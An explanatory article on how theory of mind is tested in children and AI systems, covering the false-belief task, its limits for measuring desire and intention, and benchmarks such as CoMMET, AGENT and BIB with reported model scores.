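# Testing AI systems for an understanding of desire and intention alongside false belief

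## Beliefs, desires, intentions and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use those states to predict and explain what they do. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have written tests of it for AI systems, most of which derive from the false-belief task, an experiment with young children. In that task, a character in a story is wrong about something, and the test-taker must answer according to the character's mistaken belief.

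### How mental states combine to produce an action

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. The example can be extended to include other mental states. She wants to call her sister, which is a desire. She also wants to catch a bus that is pulling up, and this desire can conflict with the first. She believes that her phone is in the purse, and this is a belief whether or not the phone is there. Her goal, the particular outcome she is pursuing at this moment, is to have the phone in her hand. Her intention, the course of action she has committed to, is to call now and let the bus go.

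No single one of these states produces the search. Without the wish to ring anyone, her belief about the phone would leave her standing there with the purse shut. If she had the same wish but thought the phone was in her coat, her hand would go to the coat. The phone's real location has no effect on where she looks first and only decides whether she finds it. The intention explains something else, namely why she is still rummaging when the bus doors close, although she wanted the bus as well. (Researchers are not consistent about the word "goal". Some use it for a desire and others for an intention.)

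Philosophers and computer scientists have a standard account of this arrangement, the belief-desire-intention model. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes its main forms. The philosopher Michael Bratman viewed people as planning agents, whose intentions are what they actually pursue by acting. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff then defined beliefs, goals and intentions precisely in a formal logic of possible worlds, in which, roughly, an agent believes a statement if it holds in every world the agent regards as possible. Software agents built on the same pattern run in a loop. The agent revises its beliefs as new sensor input arrives, generates desires from those beliefs and its existing intentions, filters out the desires it cannot realistically achieve, adopts the rest as intentions, and carries out a plan. An agent's desires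 may contradict each other, but the intentions it adopts must be consistent. The woman can want both to make the phone call and to catch the bus, but if ringing means missing the bus, she cannot sensibly intend both.

People attribute more than these three states to one another. Beaudoin and colleagues (2020) analysed theory-of-mind studies of children up to the age of five and sorted what they measured into seven categories, a taxonomy called Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS). Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) applied it to tests for AI in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*. They define beliefs as informational states that people judge to be true, desires as motivational states that need not involve any commitment, and intentions as choices with commitment, usually tied to concrete actions towards a goal. The other four categories are emotions, knowledge, percepts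 and non-literal communication. Studies of knowledge usually test whether a child understands that somebody does not know something. Percepts are what a person can see or hear from where they stand. Non-literal communication includes sarcasm, humour, deception and social gaffes.

### Why the character has to be wrong

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from a study of a chimpanzee by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who used it for the ability to attribute mental states such as purposes, knowledge and beliefs to oneself and others. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

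Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests. They showed her four half-minute films of a man in a cage trying to get at bananas. The bananas hung out of reach overhead in one film and lay outside the bars in another. In the other two, a box stood in the way, once with heavy cement blocks in it. The trainer froze the last five seconds of the film and gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. The trainer then left the room to avoid cueing her. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes came on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff argued that she was attributing to the man both a desire for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them. They also acknowledged that she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph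 that completed it, or put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done.

The journal published commentaries alongside the article, and several commentators saw a gap in the evidence. Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, which criticizes the test that resulted, and credit it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Beliefs about beliefs* (1978), and to others. Suppose you know there is chocolate in a basket, and you see somebody looking for food. You may well expect them to go to the basket, but you can predict this without thinking about their mind, because the chocolate really is there. A correct prediction therefore proves little when belief and reality agree, since an observer who tracks the other person's belief and one who tracks only the chocolate will make the same guess. Their guesses differ when the other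 person is mistaken about where the chocolate is.

Another commentator, Bennett (1978), similarly proposed in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* letting Sarah see someone turn a key while the man was not looking, or sneak the box away behind a screen. The experimenter could then change one feature of the scene at a time to vary the evidence Sarah had about what the man knew.

### The Sally-Anne task

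Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into an experiment for children in 1983. Pierre Jacob retells their story in Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?*. A puppet named Maxi and his mother put a chocolate bar in a blue cupboard, and Maxi leaves. His mother uses some of the chocolate in a cake, puts the rest in a green cupboard and leaves too. Maxi comes back wanting chocolate, and the children are asked where he will look for it.

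Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story so that children with autism could follow it. Theirs became the standard version:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

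The right answer is the basket. Sally saw the marble go into the basket and did not see Anne move it, so she still believes it is in the basket. She wants the marble, so she will look there. The child knows that the marble is in the box and has to keep that knowledge out of the answer.

The experimenter also asks two control questions. "Where is the marble really?" checks that the child noticed the move, and "Where was the marble in the beginning?" checks that the child remembers where it started. If a child misses either one, the experimenter can learn very little from a wrong answer about Sally, because the child may have lost track of the story. A child who gets both right and still says that Sally will look in the box has followed the events but answered with the marble's real location instead of where Sally believes it is.

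According to Bloom and German, four-year-olds tend to pass the false-belief task and younger children tend to fail it. The younger children score below chance because they consistently name the place where the object really is, rather than guessing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same shift from below chance to above it wherever researchers have run the task, typically in the preschool years.

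In one variant of the false-belief task, the unexpected-contents or Smarties task, the experimenter shows a child a familiar sweet tube and asks what is in it, then opens it to reveal, say, a pencil. Depending on the version, the child must then say either what they had thought was inside or what someone who has not looked inside will think. In another variant, the second-order task, the question is about what one character thinks another character believes. In the classic example, the ice-cream van test, John and Mary each learn separately that the van has moved, and John does not know that Mary has heard. The child is asked where John thinks Mary has gone for her ice cream. The correct answer is the van's old location, even though both characters know the new one.

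### Predicting an action and inferring a mental state

In Sally's story, the child reasons forward from what Sally saw to what she must believe, assumes that she wants her marble, and predicts what she will do. This is action prediction, reasoning from given mental states to behaviour. Some experimenters ask where Sally thinks the marble is instead of where she will look, but the child still has to start from what she saw and skips only the final step of predicting her action.

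The onlooker watching the woman with the purse sees her behaviour and has to work backward to the mental states behind it, which is mental-state inference. If Premack and Woodruff read Sarah's choices correctly, her films required both inference and prediction, because she had to infer from the man's struggling what he wanted and then choose what he would do about it.

Many philosophers hold that predicting an act and explaining one draw on the same knowledge. On the standard view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), both require at least the ability to attribute attitudes such as belief and desire, to attribute the content of each attitude, and to understand how the attitudes fit together.

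Inferring beliefs and desires backward from actions has its own difficulty, because different mental states can lead to the same action. The woman may be after her phone or her keys, or she may want to avoid a neighbour's eye and have no particular belief about what is in the purse. Bennett made the general point in 1978 that we can infer what an animal thinks from its actions only by assuming something about what it wants, and vice versa. This applied to the scientists' conclusions about Sarah and to any conclusions Sarah drew about the man.

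### From children to language models

A false-belief story needs only a few sentences and has a short, definite answer, so it is easy to adapt for an AI system that reads text. Ma and colleagues trace how researchers did this. In 2017, Grant and colleagues based a set of machine-readable stories on the Sally-Anne task, which led to ToMi, a 2019 benchmark that researchers still use widely. In 2018, Nematzadeh and colleagues drew on the ice-cream van test. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most work on machine theory of mind up to then had used false-belief tests, usually Sally-Anne or Smarties.

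*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), by the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, started the public argument. Kosinski gave eleven language models forty new stories, half of them unexpected-contents tasks and half "unexpected transfer" tasks of the Sally-Anne kind. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and does not look inside. The model had to continue two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and can see that it is full of something; in the second, she calls a friend to say she has just found a bag full of something. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 continued the first with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" in effectively all of 1,000 runs.

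Kosinski added controls because a model might get this right by assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken. Each story had three true-belief versions. In the popcorn-bag story, Sam looks inside before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. ChatGPT-4 gave the right answer in all three, but was less certain when Sam had looked inside, answering "popcorn" 88.5% of the time and "chocolate" 11.5%. Kosinski then repeated all four versions with the two foods swapped. Each task therefore had eight scenarios with two prompts each, and a model had to get all sixteen prompts right to solve it. The smaller and older models solved no tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) solved 20%. ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-old children in earlier studies.

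Those models are now long out of date, and their successors rarely fail the plain version of the task. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave three Sally-Anne stories at each level to OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), DeepSeek's R1 (2025), xAI's Grok-3-mini (2025), and to Anthropic's Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning. They asked first where the object really was and then what the character believed, and gave full marks only if both the answer and the explanation were right. Every model scored 100% on the first-order stories. All but Grok-3-mini also scored 100% on the second-order stories. Grok-3-mini scored 67% after treating two characters' separate knowledge as shared.

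A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models for the probability that a character would look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the one that held the object. GPT-4o (2024) was much less consistent, giving the right container 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. By November 2026, Sahin, Webb and Frankland could start from models' success on the classic task and ask which internal components produce it. Most of the work in their paper, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from 2024.

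## What a false-belief test leaves unmeasured

Current models rarely get Sally's story wrong, but a system could score full marks on such tests without reasoning about desire. Predicting where Sally will look takes both her belief about the marble and her desire for it. Test writers vary the names, the containers and what the character has seen, and so what the character believes, but the character always comes back wanting the object that moved.

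### Four versions of Sally's story

Suppose the test varies Sally's desire as well as her belief. In every story, the basket and the box each hold a scarf, and Anne moves Sally's marble from the basket to the box. Sally either watches the move and has a true belief about where the marble is, or is out of the room and has a false one. In half of the stories she comes back for the marble, as usual. In the other half she comes back for a scarf and wants to avoid the marble because it is sticky with jam, so she will open whichever container she thinks the marble is not in.

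This is a crossed design, which pairs every value of one mental state with every value of another. For each of the four combinations, the table gives the right answer and the answers of two simple responders. One always names the place where Sally believes the marble is, and the other always names where it really is.

| Sally's desire | Sally's belief | Where she will go | Responder naming the believed location | Responder naming the real location |
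|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the marble | True (box) | Box | Box: right | Box: right |
| Wants the marble | False (basket) | Basket | Basket: right | Box: wrong |
| Wants to avoid it | True (box) | Basket | Box: wrong | Box: wrong |
| Wants to avoid it | False (basket) | Box | Basket: wrong | Box: right |
| Score | | | 50% | 50% |

A responder that always names the location where the character believes the object to be would score 100% on an ordinary false-belief test, including the true-belief controls. On this test, it gets both "want" conditions right and both "avoid" conditions wrong.

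No rule that ignores desire can score above 50%. The two false-belief stories differ only in what Sally wants, and their right answers are opposite, so a rule that ignores her desire gives both the same answer and must get one wrong. The same is true of the two true-belief stories. A rule that considers desire but ignores belief can't score above 50% either, for the same reason.

A system can score above 50% without working out anything about Sally. If it answers "basket" whenever a story mentions an absence or an aversion, and "box" otherwise, it gets three of the four stories right and fails only the one where she is both mistaken and keen to avoid the marble. A right answer to that story is also weak evidence by itself, because a system that always gives the marble's actual location gets it right too, so the researcher has to look at all four answers together.

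Developmental psychologists already use this layout. Alan Leslie and colleagues gave children stories about characters who want to avoid something. In *Desires and beliefs*, Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025) read eight second-order stories, two for each combination of desire and belief, to 59 Italian children aged five to eight. Only the older children beat chance, and only when the desire was to obtain something and the belief was true. Chance was a strict standard, because a child also had to answer the control questions correctly to earn credit, so a guesser would score below 50%. But avoidance does seem to add difficulty of its own, even for adults. In the brain-stimulation study *Does the right temporo-parietal junction play a role*, adults were slower and less accurate when a character wanted to avoid something, just as they were when a character's belief was false.

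### One act at one moment

Even the four-cell design doesn't measure whether a system understands intention. Sally might have decided to find her marble, or she might only like the idea of having it and forget about it as soon as Anne offers her a biscuit. In both cases, she thinks the marble is in the basket and goes there first. A system that predicts this first step gives the same correct answer in both cases, so its score doesn't show whether it can tell them apart.

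The difference comes out later. When the basket turns out to be empty, the committed Sally tries the box and the other one wanders off. The committed Sally turns down the biscuit, or eats it and goes back to searching. She will also stop looking if Anne hands her the marble, because commitment is not the same as repeating an action regardless. A false-belief story ends before any of this can happen. To test for commitment, a researcher needs at least one further moment, with an obstacle, a temptation or a change of circumstances in between. (Kennington, whom Ma and colleagues cite, has called for AI researchers to treat intention more explicitly.)

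A single act is weak evidence about desire. If Sally opens the basket while the marble is in the box, she may be wrong about where the marble is, or she may want something else from the basket. People readily accept the second explanation. In one experiment in *Theory of Mind in the Wild*, adults accepted or rejected possible explanations of a character's search. When the character approached a different object from the one the story was about, participants accepted "wanted that other object" 51.4% of the time, versus 15.5% in a comparison condition. The false-belief task avoids this ambiguity by stating the character's desire in advance.

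### Bloom and German's two reasons

In 2000, Bloom and German gave two independent reasons to stop using the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind.

Bloom and German's first point is that passing takes more than theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. When experimenters simplify the wording or provide a memory aid, three-year-olds often pass. Defenders of the task replied that children simply acquire the concept of false belief six months or a year earlier than people had thought. Bloom and German therefore put more weight on tasks that are about as hard but involve no false belief.

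One of these is the false-photograph task. An experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks the child what the photograph shows. Another is the screens task of Roth and Leslie (1998):

1. The experimenter puts a marble in a box that stands beside a basket, then hides both behind a screen.
2. In front of the screen go a replica box and a replica basket. The experimenter puts a marble in the replica box and then moves it to the replica basket.
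3. The child says where the marble behind the screen is.

The correct answer is the box. Nobody in the scene is mistaken about anything, and the child only has to answer from the hidden arrangement instead of the visible one. Three-year-olds fail both tasks, so their failure with Sally cannot show that beliefs in particular are the problem. Older autistic children, by contrast, pass the photograph and screens tasks but still fail the false-belief task, so we can infer that they have a specific difficulty with false belief.

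The second reason is that theory of mind involves more than passing this task. Children under two attribute goals to others, join in pretence, and copy what an adult was trying to do as well as what the adult did. In an experiment by O'Neill (1996), two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and point to it if their parent had been absent when it was put there. Bloom and German add that the false-belief task doesn't distinguish three-year-olds from older autistic children, since both fail it, even though three-year-olds are far better at communicating, pretending and engaging with what other people do.

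Later work supports the idea that a person's understanding of desire can differ from their understanding of belief. In the brain-imaging study *Children’s belief- and desire-reasoning in the temporoparietal junction*, children answered correctly 90.3% of the time about people with differing desires and 62.3% of the time about people with differing beliefs.

Bloom and German did not want to abolish the task, despite their paper's title. They thought it useful for comparing how hard children find it to reason about beliefs, photographs and drawings, and for studying people with cognitive or linguistic impairments. They also thought that passing is informative even when failing is not, and that a pass by a chimpanzee or a two-year-old would be an important finding.

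This asymmetry is much weaker for AI systems. A chimpanzee cannot have learned about the test from written descriptions, but Ma and colleagues point out that a language model's training text may include the papers that describe these experiments, so a pass could reflect familiarity. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make a related point with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches its head. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself. Hu and colleagues think researchers make a similar mistake when they move from "passes the Sally-Anne task" to "can attribute false belief" to "has theory of mind". The four-cell table shows one gap in that chain,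 since a responder with no grasp of desire gets through the first two steps.

### The case for testing belief alone

There are still good reasons to hold desire fixed. If a researcher changes only what Sally saw and the system's answer changes, the cause is clear. True-belief stories can then serve as a baseline. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to distinguish a model that cannot follow the story from one that follows it but does not work out what the character believes.

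Mistakes are also easier to diagnose in the standard story. A system that says Sally will look in the box has almost certainly answered with the marble's real location. If she instead knows the marble is in the box and wants to avoid it, the right answer is the basket. A system that says "box" may have forgotten that she dislikes the marble, or it may have remembered this but wrongly assumed she thinks the marble is in the basket. Researchers using a crossed design can tell these mistakes apart only from the pattern of answers across cells, which requires more items and assumes that the system makes the same mistake consistently.

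Hardly anyone disputes the answer to the standard false-belief question. Sally did not see the marble being moved, so she will go to the basket. The answer can be less clear when the question also involves desire. If Sally wants to avoid the marble, she should open a container other than the one she thinks it is in, but with three containers that leaves two right answers, and if she dislikes the marble enough she might not open any. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people agree on such questions by having pairs of trained graduate students independently answer a benchmark of 46 tasks. The pairs agreed on 96% of the questions about moved objects, but on only 77% in a task about predicting actions from intentions. On review, an expert found real defects in 14% of the intention questions, twice the rate for the moved-object questions. But agreement was 100% on three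 of the five desire tasks and only 72% on second-order false beliefs, so the clarity of the answer evidently depends at least as much on the question as on the mental state.

Hu and colleagues argue that, for scientific purposes, a test should be "pure", meaning that it isolates the ability under study. Harder items tend to add other demands, such as longer texts, more characters, or the physics of a see-through bag in altered false-belief stories, and a model may fail because of those. This is a strong argument against complicating a test, but it doesn't justify testing only belief, and Hu and colleagues recommend two tightly controlled benchmarks that go further. AGENT covers goal preferences and how characters weigh effort against reward, and the stories in BigToM can vary a character's goals as well as what the character has seen and believes.

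### What AI benchmarks cover

How heavily AI benchmarks focus on belief depends on which ones are counted. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) surveys thirteen that use stories, conversations or videos. All thirteen test belief, and five test nothing else. Most of the methods it reviews for improving models' scores also target questions about belief.

Tong and colleagues compared eleven earlier benchmarks by the specific abilities each covers. Ten cover belief in some form, and nine of those include the moved-object false belief of the Sally-Anne task. Four cover at least one ability related to desire, and three cover at least one related to intention.

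In the list that Ma and colleagues drew up in 2023, by contrast, 11 of the 21 benchmarks cover intention and 10 cover belief. Besides stories for language models, the list includes cartoons, grid worlds and collaborative building games, which often centre on what a character is trying to do. Even here, only four benchmarks cover desire, and only one, a 2010 dataset about drawing inferences from conversations, covers belief, desire and intention together.

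So desire is neglected on either count, and intention is neglected mainly in the text benchmarks that researchers use for language models. These tallies are also generous, because a benchmark counts as covering an ability if some of its items test it, even if no item requires the system to combine that ability with another. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that only 5 of 49 papers testing language models used anything besides text.

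The familiar tasks also leave little room for higher scores. Tong and colleagues averaged the accuracy of 22 models, some of them from 2023, on each question. These averages clustered between 90% and 100% for the types of task already included in earlier benchmarks, but were spread much more widely for the new tasks they introduced.

A high score on belief would matter less as a limitation if it predicted the rest. It does not do so reliably. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, adapted a set of picture-book tasks for children into 591 short illustrated stories, with questions at several points in each. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question in it correctly. These are the text-only results for the five newest models they tested, on stories that need no picture:

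| | Belief | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 74% | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 87% | 93% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 93% | 100% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 96% | 100% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Human participants | 84% | 100% | 67% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite beats Claude Haiku 4.5 on belief but trails it on intention. The steps between the scores imply that there were only 21 intention stories, so each is worth almost five points. The reversal therefore depends on just two stories, but the 50-point gap between Gemini's belief and intention scores is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample. The strongest model does nearly as well on intention as on belief, at least in text. On the stories that require a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 27% of the intention items correctly and GPT-5.4 answered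 24%, compared with 40% for people.

The desire column consists mostly of simple items, in which the story states what somebody likes and the model's answer has to be consistent with that. Its results don't show that desire is a solved problem.

### Systems that have to find out what someone wants

The practical argument for wider tests starts from the fact that an assistant isn't told in advance what a person wants. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes a robot that helps in a hospital. It would have to find out what a patient wants, partly by asking sensible questions, and realise that a patient who shifts to the right is trying to get nearer to something. It might also have to work with a patient who needs to take the right medicine and may not be telling the truth. A false-belief test covers very little of this.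 Even when the patient has no false belief, the robot may be useless because it has misjudged what the patient wants.

People's desires also change, sometimes without others finding out. In one CoMMET story, Leo tells his mother in a toy shop that he wants a red race car. While she queues, he changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she does not hear him. The race cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot instead and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is disappointed, then surprised when he opens the bag. To explain his surprise, a model has to track Leo's new desire, his mother's outdated belief about it, and Leo's mistaken belief that she heard him.

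Models do far worse on this kind of story than on simple questions about desire. In text, Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of the stories entirely right and GPT-5.4 got 48%. Most errors came at the final question, where the most common wrong answer was that Leo thought his mother did not know he had changed his mind. But the human participants got only 25%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to adults overthinking the story or missing details. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks theory of mind, though it is better evidence of a practical risk. An assistant that shops, books or writes on someone's behalf acts, like the mother, on the last request it registered, and the person may have since changed their mind.

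Conversation raises the same difficulty over a longer period. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) notes that newer benchmarks have added emotion, intention and perception, but that most still present a single scene and so do not cover how someone's state of mind changes from one social situation to the next. The paper proposes testing whether a model can choose a supportive thing to say as those states shift. Chen and colleagues argued in their 2025 survey that benchmarks in which the model only observes are insufficient, and that researchers should also study models as agents that make decisions. Of the 21 benchmarks on Ma and colleagues' list, only three treated the tested system as a participant that perceives, communicates and acts.

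However, van der Meulen and colleagues also warn against assuming that every social exchange calls for advanced theory of mind. When a colleague in a hot office asks someone to open the window, that person usually opens it, and wonders about the colleague's reasons only after noticing that the colleague is sitting closer to the window. People rely on such scripts most of the time, and an assistant that has seen enough similar requests could do the same and serve its users well. Reasoning about desire and intention becomes necessary when the script doesn't fit the situation, as when the patient's request does not match what the patient is doing. A test made up of routine requests would miss these cases, just as a false-belief test does.

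## Testing whether a system can infer what an agent wants

A false-belief story states what the character wants, but in ordinary life an observer usually has to infer this from what someone does. Infants begin to do so years before they pass the false-belief task. Psychologists have designed experiments to measure this ability, and computer scientists have adapted several of them to test machines.

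### Tests for infants and young children

Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) tested 14- and 18-month-olds with a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. The experimenter tasted both foods, looked disgusted by one and delighted by the other, then held out her hand and asked for more. When she pretended to love the broccoli and hate the crackers, the 18-month-olds tended to give her broccoli, although they preferred crackers themselves. The 14-month-olds tended to give her crackers. The test needs this difference in taste, just as a false-belief story needs the character's mistake. If the experimenter had liked crackers too, a child could have pleased her by handing over its own favourite.

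Younger infants can't respond to a request like this, so researchers measure how long they look at an event, since infants tend to look longer at things they did not expect. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amanda Woodward (1998) used this method with infants of 5 and 9 months. The infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. Infants looked longer when the hand made the same movement to the left, now reaching the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. This suggests that they expected the hand to go after the same toy, wherever it was.

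György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a big circle. After the obstacle was removed, the infants were surprised when the small circle made the same jump, but not when it went straight across. Infants who had seen an agent take needless detours from the start formed no expectation about what it would do next.

How much these infants understand is uncertain. Gergely and Csibra argued that an infant could judge whether a movement is a sensible way of reaching an outcome without attributing any mental state to the agent. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also notes a dispute about whether looking-time measures of theory of mind are reliable and replicable.

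Henry Wellman and David Liu (2004) tested preschool children by asking them questions in a set of short tasks, arranged in order of difficulty. Children typically first grasp that two people can want different things, then that they can hold different beliefs about something when the child does not know who is right. They next understand that someone who has not looked in a box does not know what is in it, then that someone can hold a false belief, and finally that people can hide what they feel. In the version of the desire task that Chen and colleagues wrote for CoMMET, the test-taker chooses between an apple and a chocolate bar, learns that Sam prefers the other one, and says which Sam will pick.

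This order is evidence that children understand desire before false belief, but the two items also differ in what the child has to set aside. To answer about Sally, the child has to set aside a fact, the marble's real location, whereas the snack question only requires setting aside a preference, because there is no fact about which snack is better.

### ToMnet and its coloured objects

In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict what other artificial agents will do. Mao and colleagues describe the setting as a grid of 11 by 11 squares with some walls and four coloured objects. An agent receives a reward for reaching an object and a small penalty for each step and each collision with a wall. Agents differ in which object they value most. ToMnet condenses a record of an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers that characterises the agent,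 then combines the list with the current layout to predict the agent's next moves.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave ToMnet a version of the Sally-Anne task. An agent that prefers the blue object first has to visit another square, and on the way there, the blue object swaps places with another object. ToMnet has to predict whether the agent will head for the blue object's old location or its new one. The researchers reported that ToMnet passed. This task involves more than the original Sally-Anne task because ToMnet isn't told which object the agent wants.

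Researchers have raised two objections to calling this an infant-like ability. Mao and colleagues cite Julian Jara-Ettinger's calculation that ToMnet needed 32 million training samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Gandhi and colleagues add that the training and test episodes came from the same distribution, so it is hard to tell how abstract or flexible the network's knowledge was. AGENT and BIB, two benchmarks from 2021, were attempts to test this.

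### AGENT

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, turned four infant experiments into 3D animations of a cone, cube or ball moving among walls, ramps and gaps. In each trial, the system first watches one or more familiarisation videos of an agent and then a test video of the same agent, which is either expected or surprising. The four scenarios are:

- **Goal preferences**, after Woodward. The agent goes to one of two objects. In the surprising video it later goes to the other.
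- **Action efficiency**, after Gergely and colleagues. The agent gets past an obstacle to reach its goal. In the surprising video it keeps to the old path after the obstacle has gone.
- **Unobserved constraints**, after a study by Csibra and colleagues (2003). The agent jumps behind a screen. The screen then falls, and in the surprising video there is nothing behind it that required a jump.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs**, after Liu and colleagues (2017). The agent climbs a medium-sized wall for one object but gives up at a high one. For the other object it climbs a low wall and gives up at a medium one. In the surprising video, with both objects available, it goes to the one for which it was willing to do less.

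The system gives every test video a surprise score. Shu and colleagues pair surprising videos with expected ones that follow the same familiarisation, and measure accuracy as the share of pairs in which the surprising video scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. For a human baseline, 300 adults rated videos from 240 trials for surprise on a scale from 0 to 100, with ten people rating each trial. The surprising video had the higher average rating in every pair, and a single person's ratings ordered the pair correctly 91% of the time.

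An extended version of ToMnet, called ToMnet-G, reached 90% when trained on every type of trial. This score is similar to human performance, but the results on the four types of goal-preference trial suggest that ToMnet-G is worse than people at using an agent's preference to predict its choice. In two types, the less preferred object is harder to reach in the test video, so a system can predict the choice from the obstacles alone. ToMnet-G scored 100% on both. In the other two, both objects are equally hard to reach, so a system can predict the choice only from the agent's preference. ToMnet-G scored 57% and 67% on these, while people scored 95% and 92%.

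ToMnet-G also did poorly on kinds of trial that it had not trained on. Its overall accuracy fell to 65% when Shu and colleagues held out one type of trial at a time, and to 71% when they held out a whole scenario. In one held-out type, the surprising video shows the agent passing through a solid wall. ToMnet-G rated this video the less surprising of the two in 95% of pairs.

The other model, BIPaCK, starts with a physics simulator and a planner. It uses inverse planning, searching for the rewards and costs that would make the observed path a good plan. It scored 96% after training on everything and 94% in both held-out conditions. However, its designers had built in much of what the test measures, including the assumption that agents pursue objects. Woodward had tested whether infants make that assumption. For the main results, the designers gave both models the exact positions of everything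 in the scene.

### BIB

Gandhi and colleagues used plainer animations for BIB, in which simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and then a test trial, which has two versions, one with a plausible ending and one with an implausible ending. The system should rate the implausible ending as less expected than the plausible one. Where possible, the implausible ending looks more like the familiarisation trials, so a system that responds only to visual similarity will choose wrongly.

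There are five task sets. In the preference task, an agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place, and then the objects swap positions. In the multi-agent task, a new agent appears, and the system should have no firm expectation about what it prefers. In the inaccessible-goal task, walls surround the preferred object, so going to the other object is no longer odd. In the instrumental-action task, the agent has to fetch a key to remove a barrier, and should ignore the key when nothing blocks its way. The efficiency task follows Gergely's study and includes an irrational agent that wanders during familiarisation.

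The benchmark's 28,000 training episodes all have plausible endings and teach the elements separately. In the episodes about preference, for example, both objects are right beside the agent, so a system has to combine what it learns there with what it learns elsewhere about moving around a grid.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two networks to predict the agent's next action and one to predict the next video frame. Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, set their own model against these three. Chance is again 50%:

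| Task set | Action predictor (feed-forward) | Action predictor (recurrent) | Frame predictor (recurrent) | Hierarchical Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| Instrumental action | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 98.5% |
| Efficiency | 88.8% | 82.5% | 83.1% | 96.0% |

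The feed-forward network scored 26.3%, worse than guessing, because it had learned that the agent likes a place. Woodward ruled out this interpretation for infants. The recurrent networks mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of its past choices.

The higher scores further down the table partly reflect simple rules. All three networks were good at predicting short paths, but the recurrent ones also expected a short path from an agent that had wandered in all eight familiarisation trials. On the instrumental task, the recurrent networks tended to predict that the agent would go straight to its goal. That rule works when nothing is in the way, but their scores fell to 57% and 63% when a barrier blocked the goal.

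Tan and colleagues' model has a built-in assumption, not learned from examples, that every agent has some probability of choosing each object and some level of efficiency. It estimates both from the eight familiarisation trials. The model is "hierarchical" because these estimates apply to the agent across trials, while each goal applies to a single trial.

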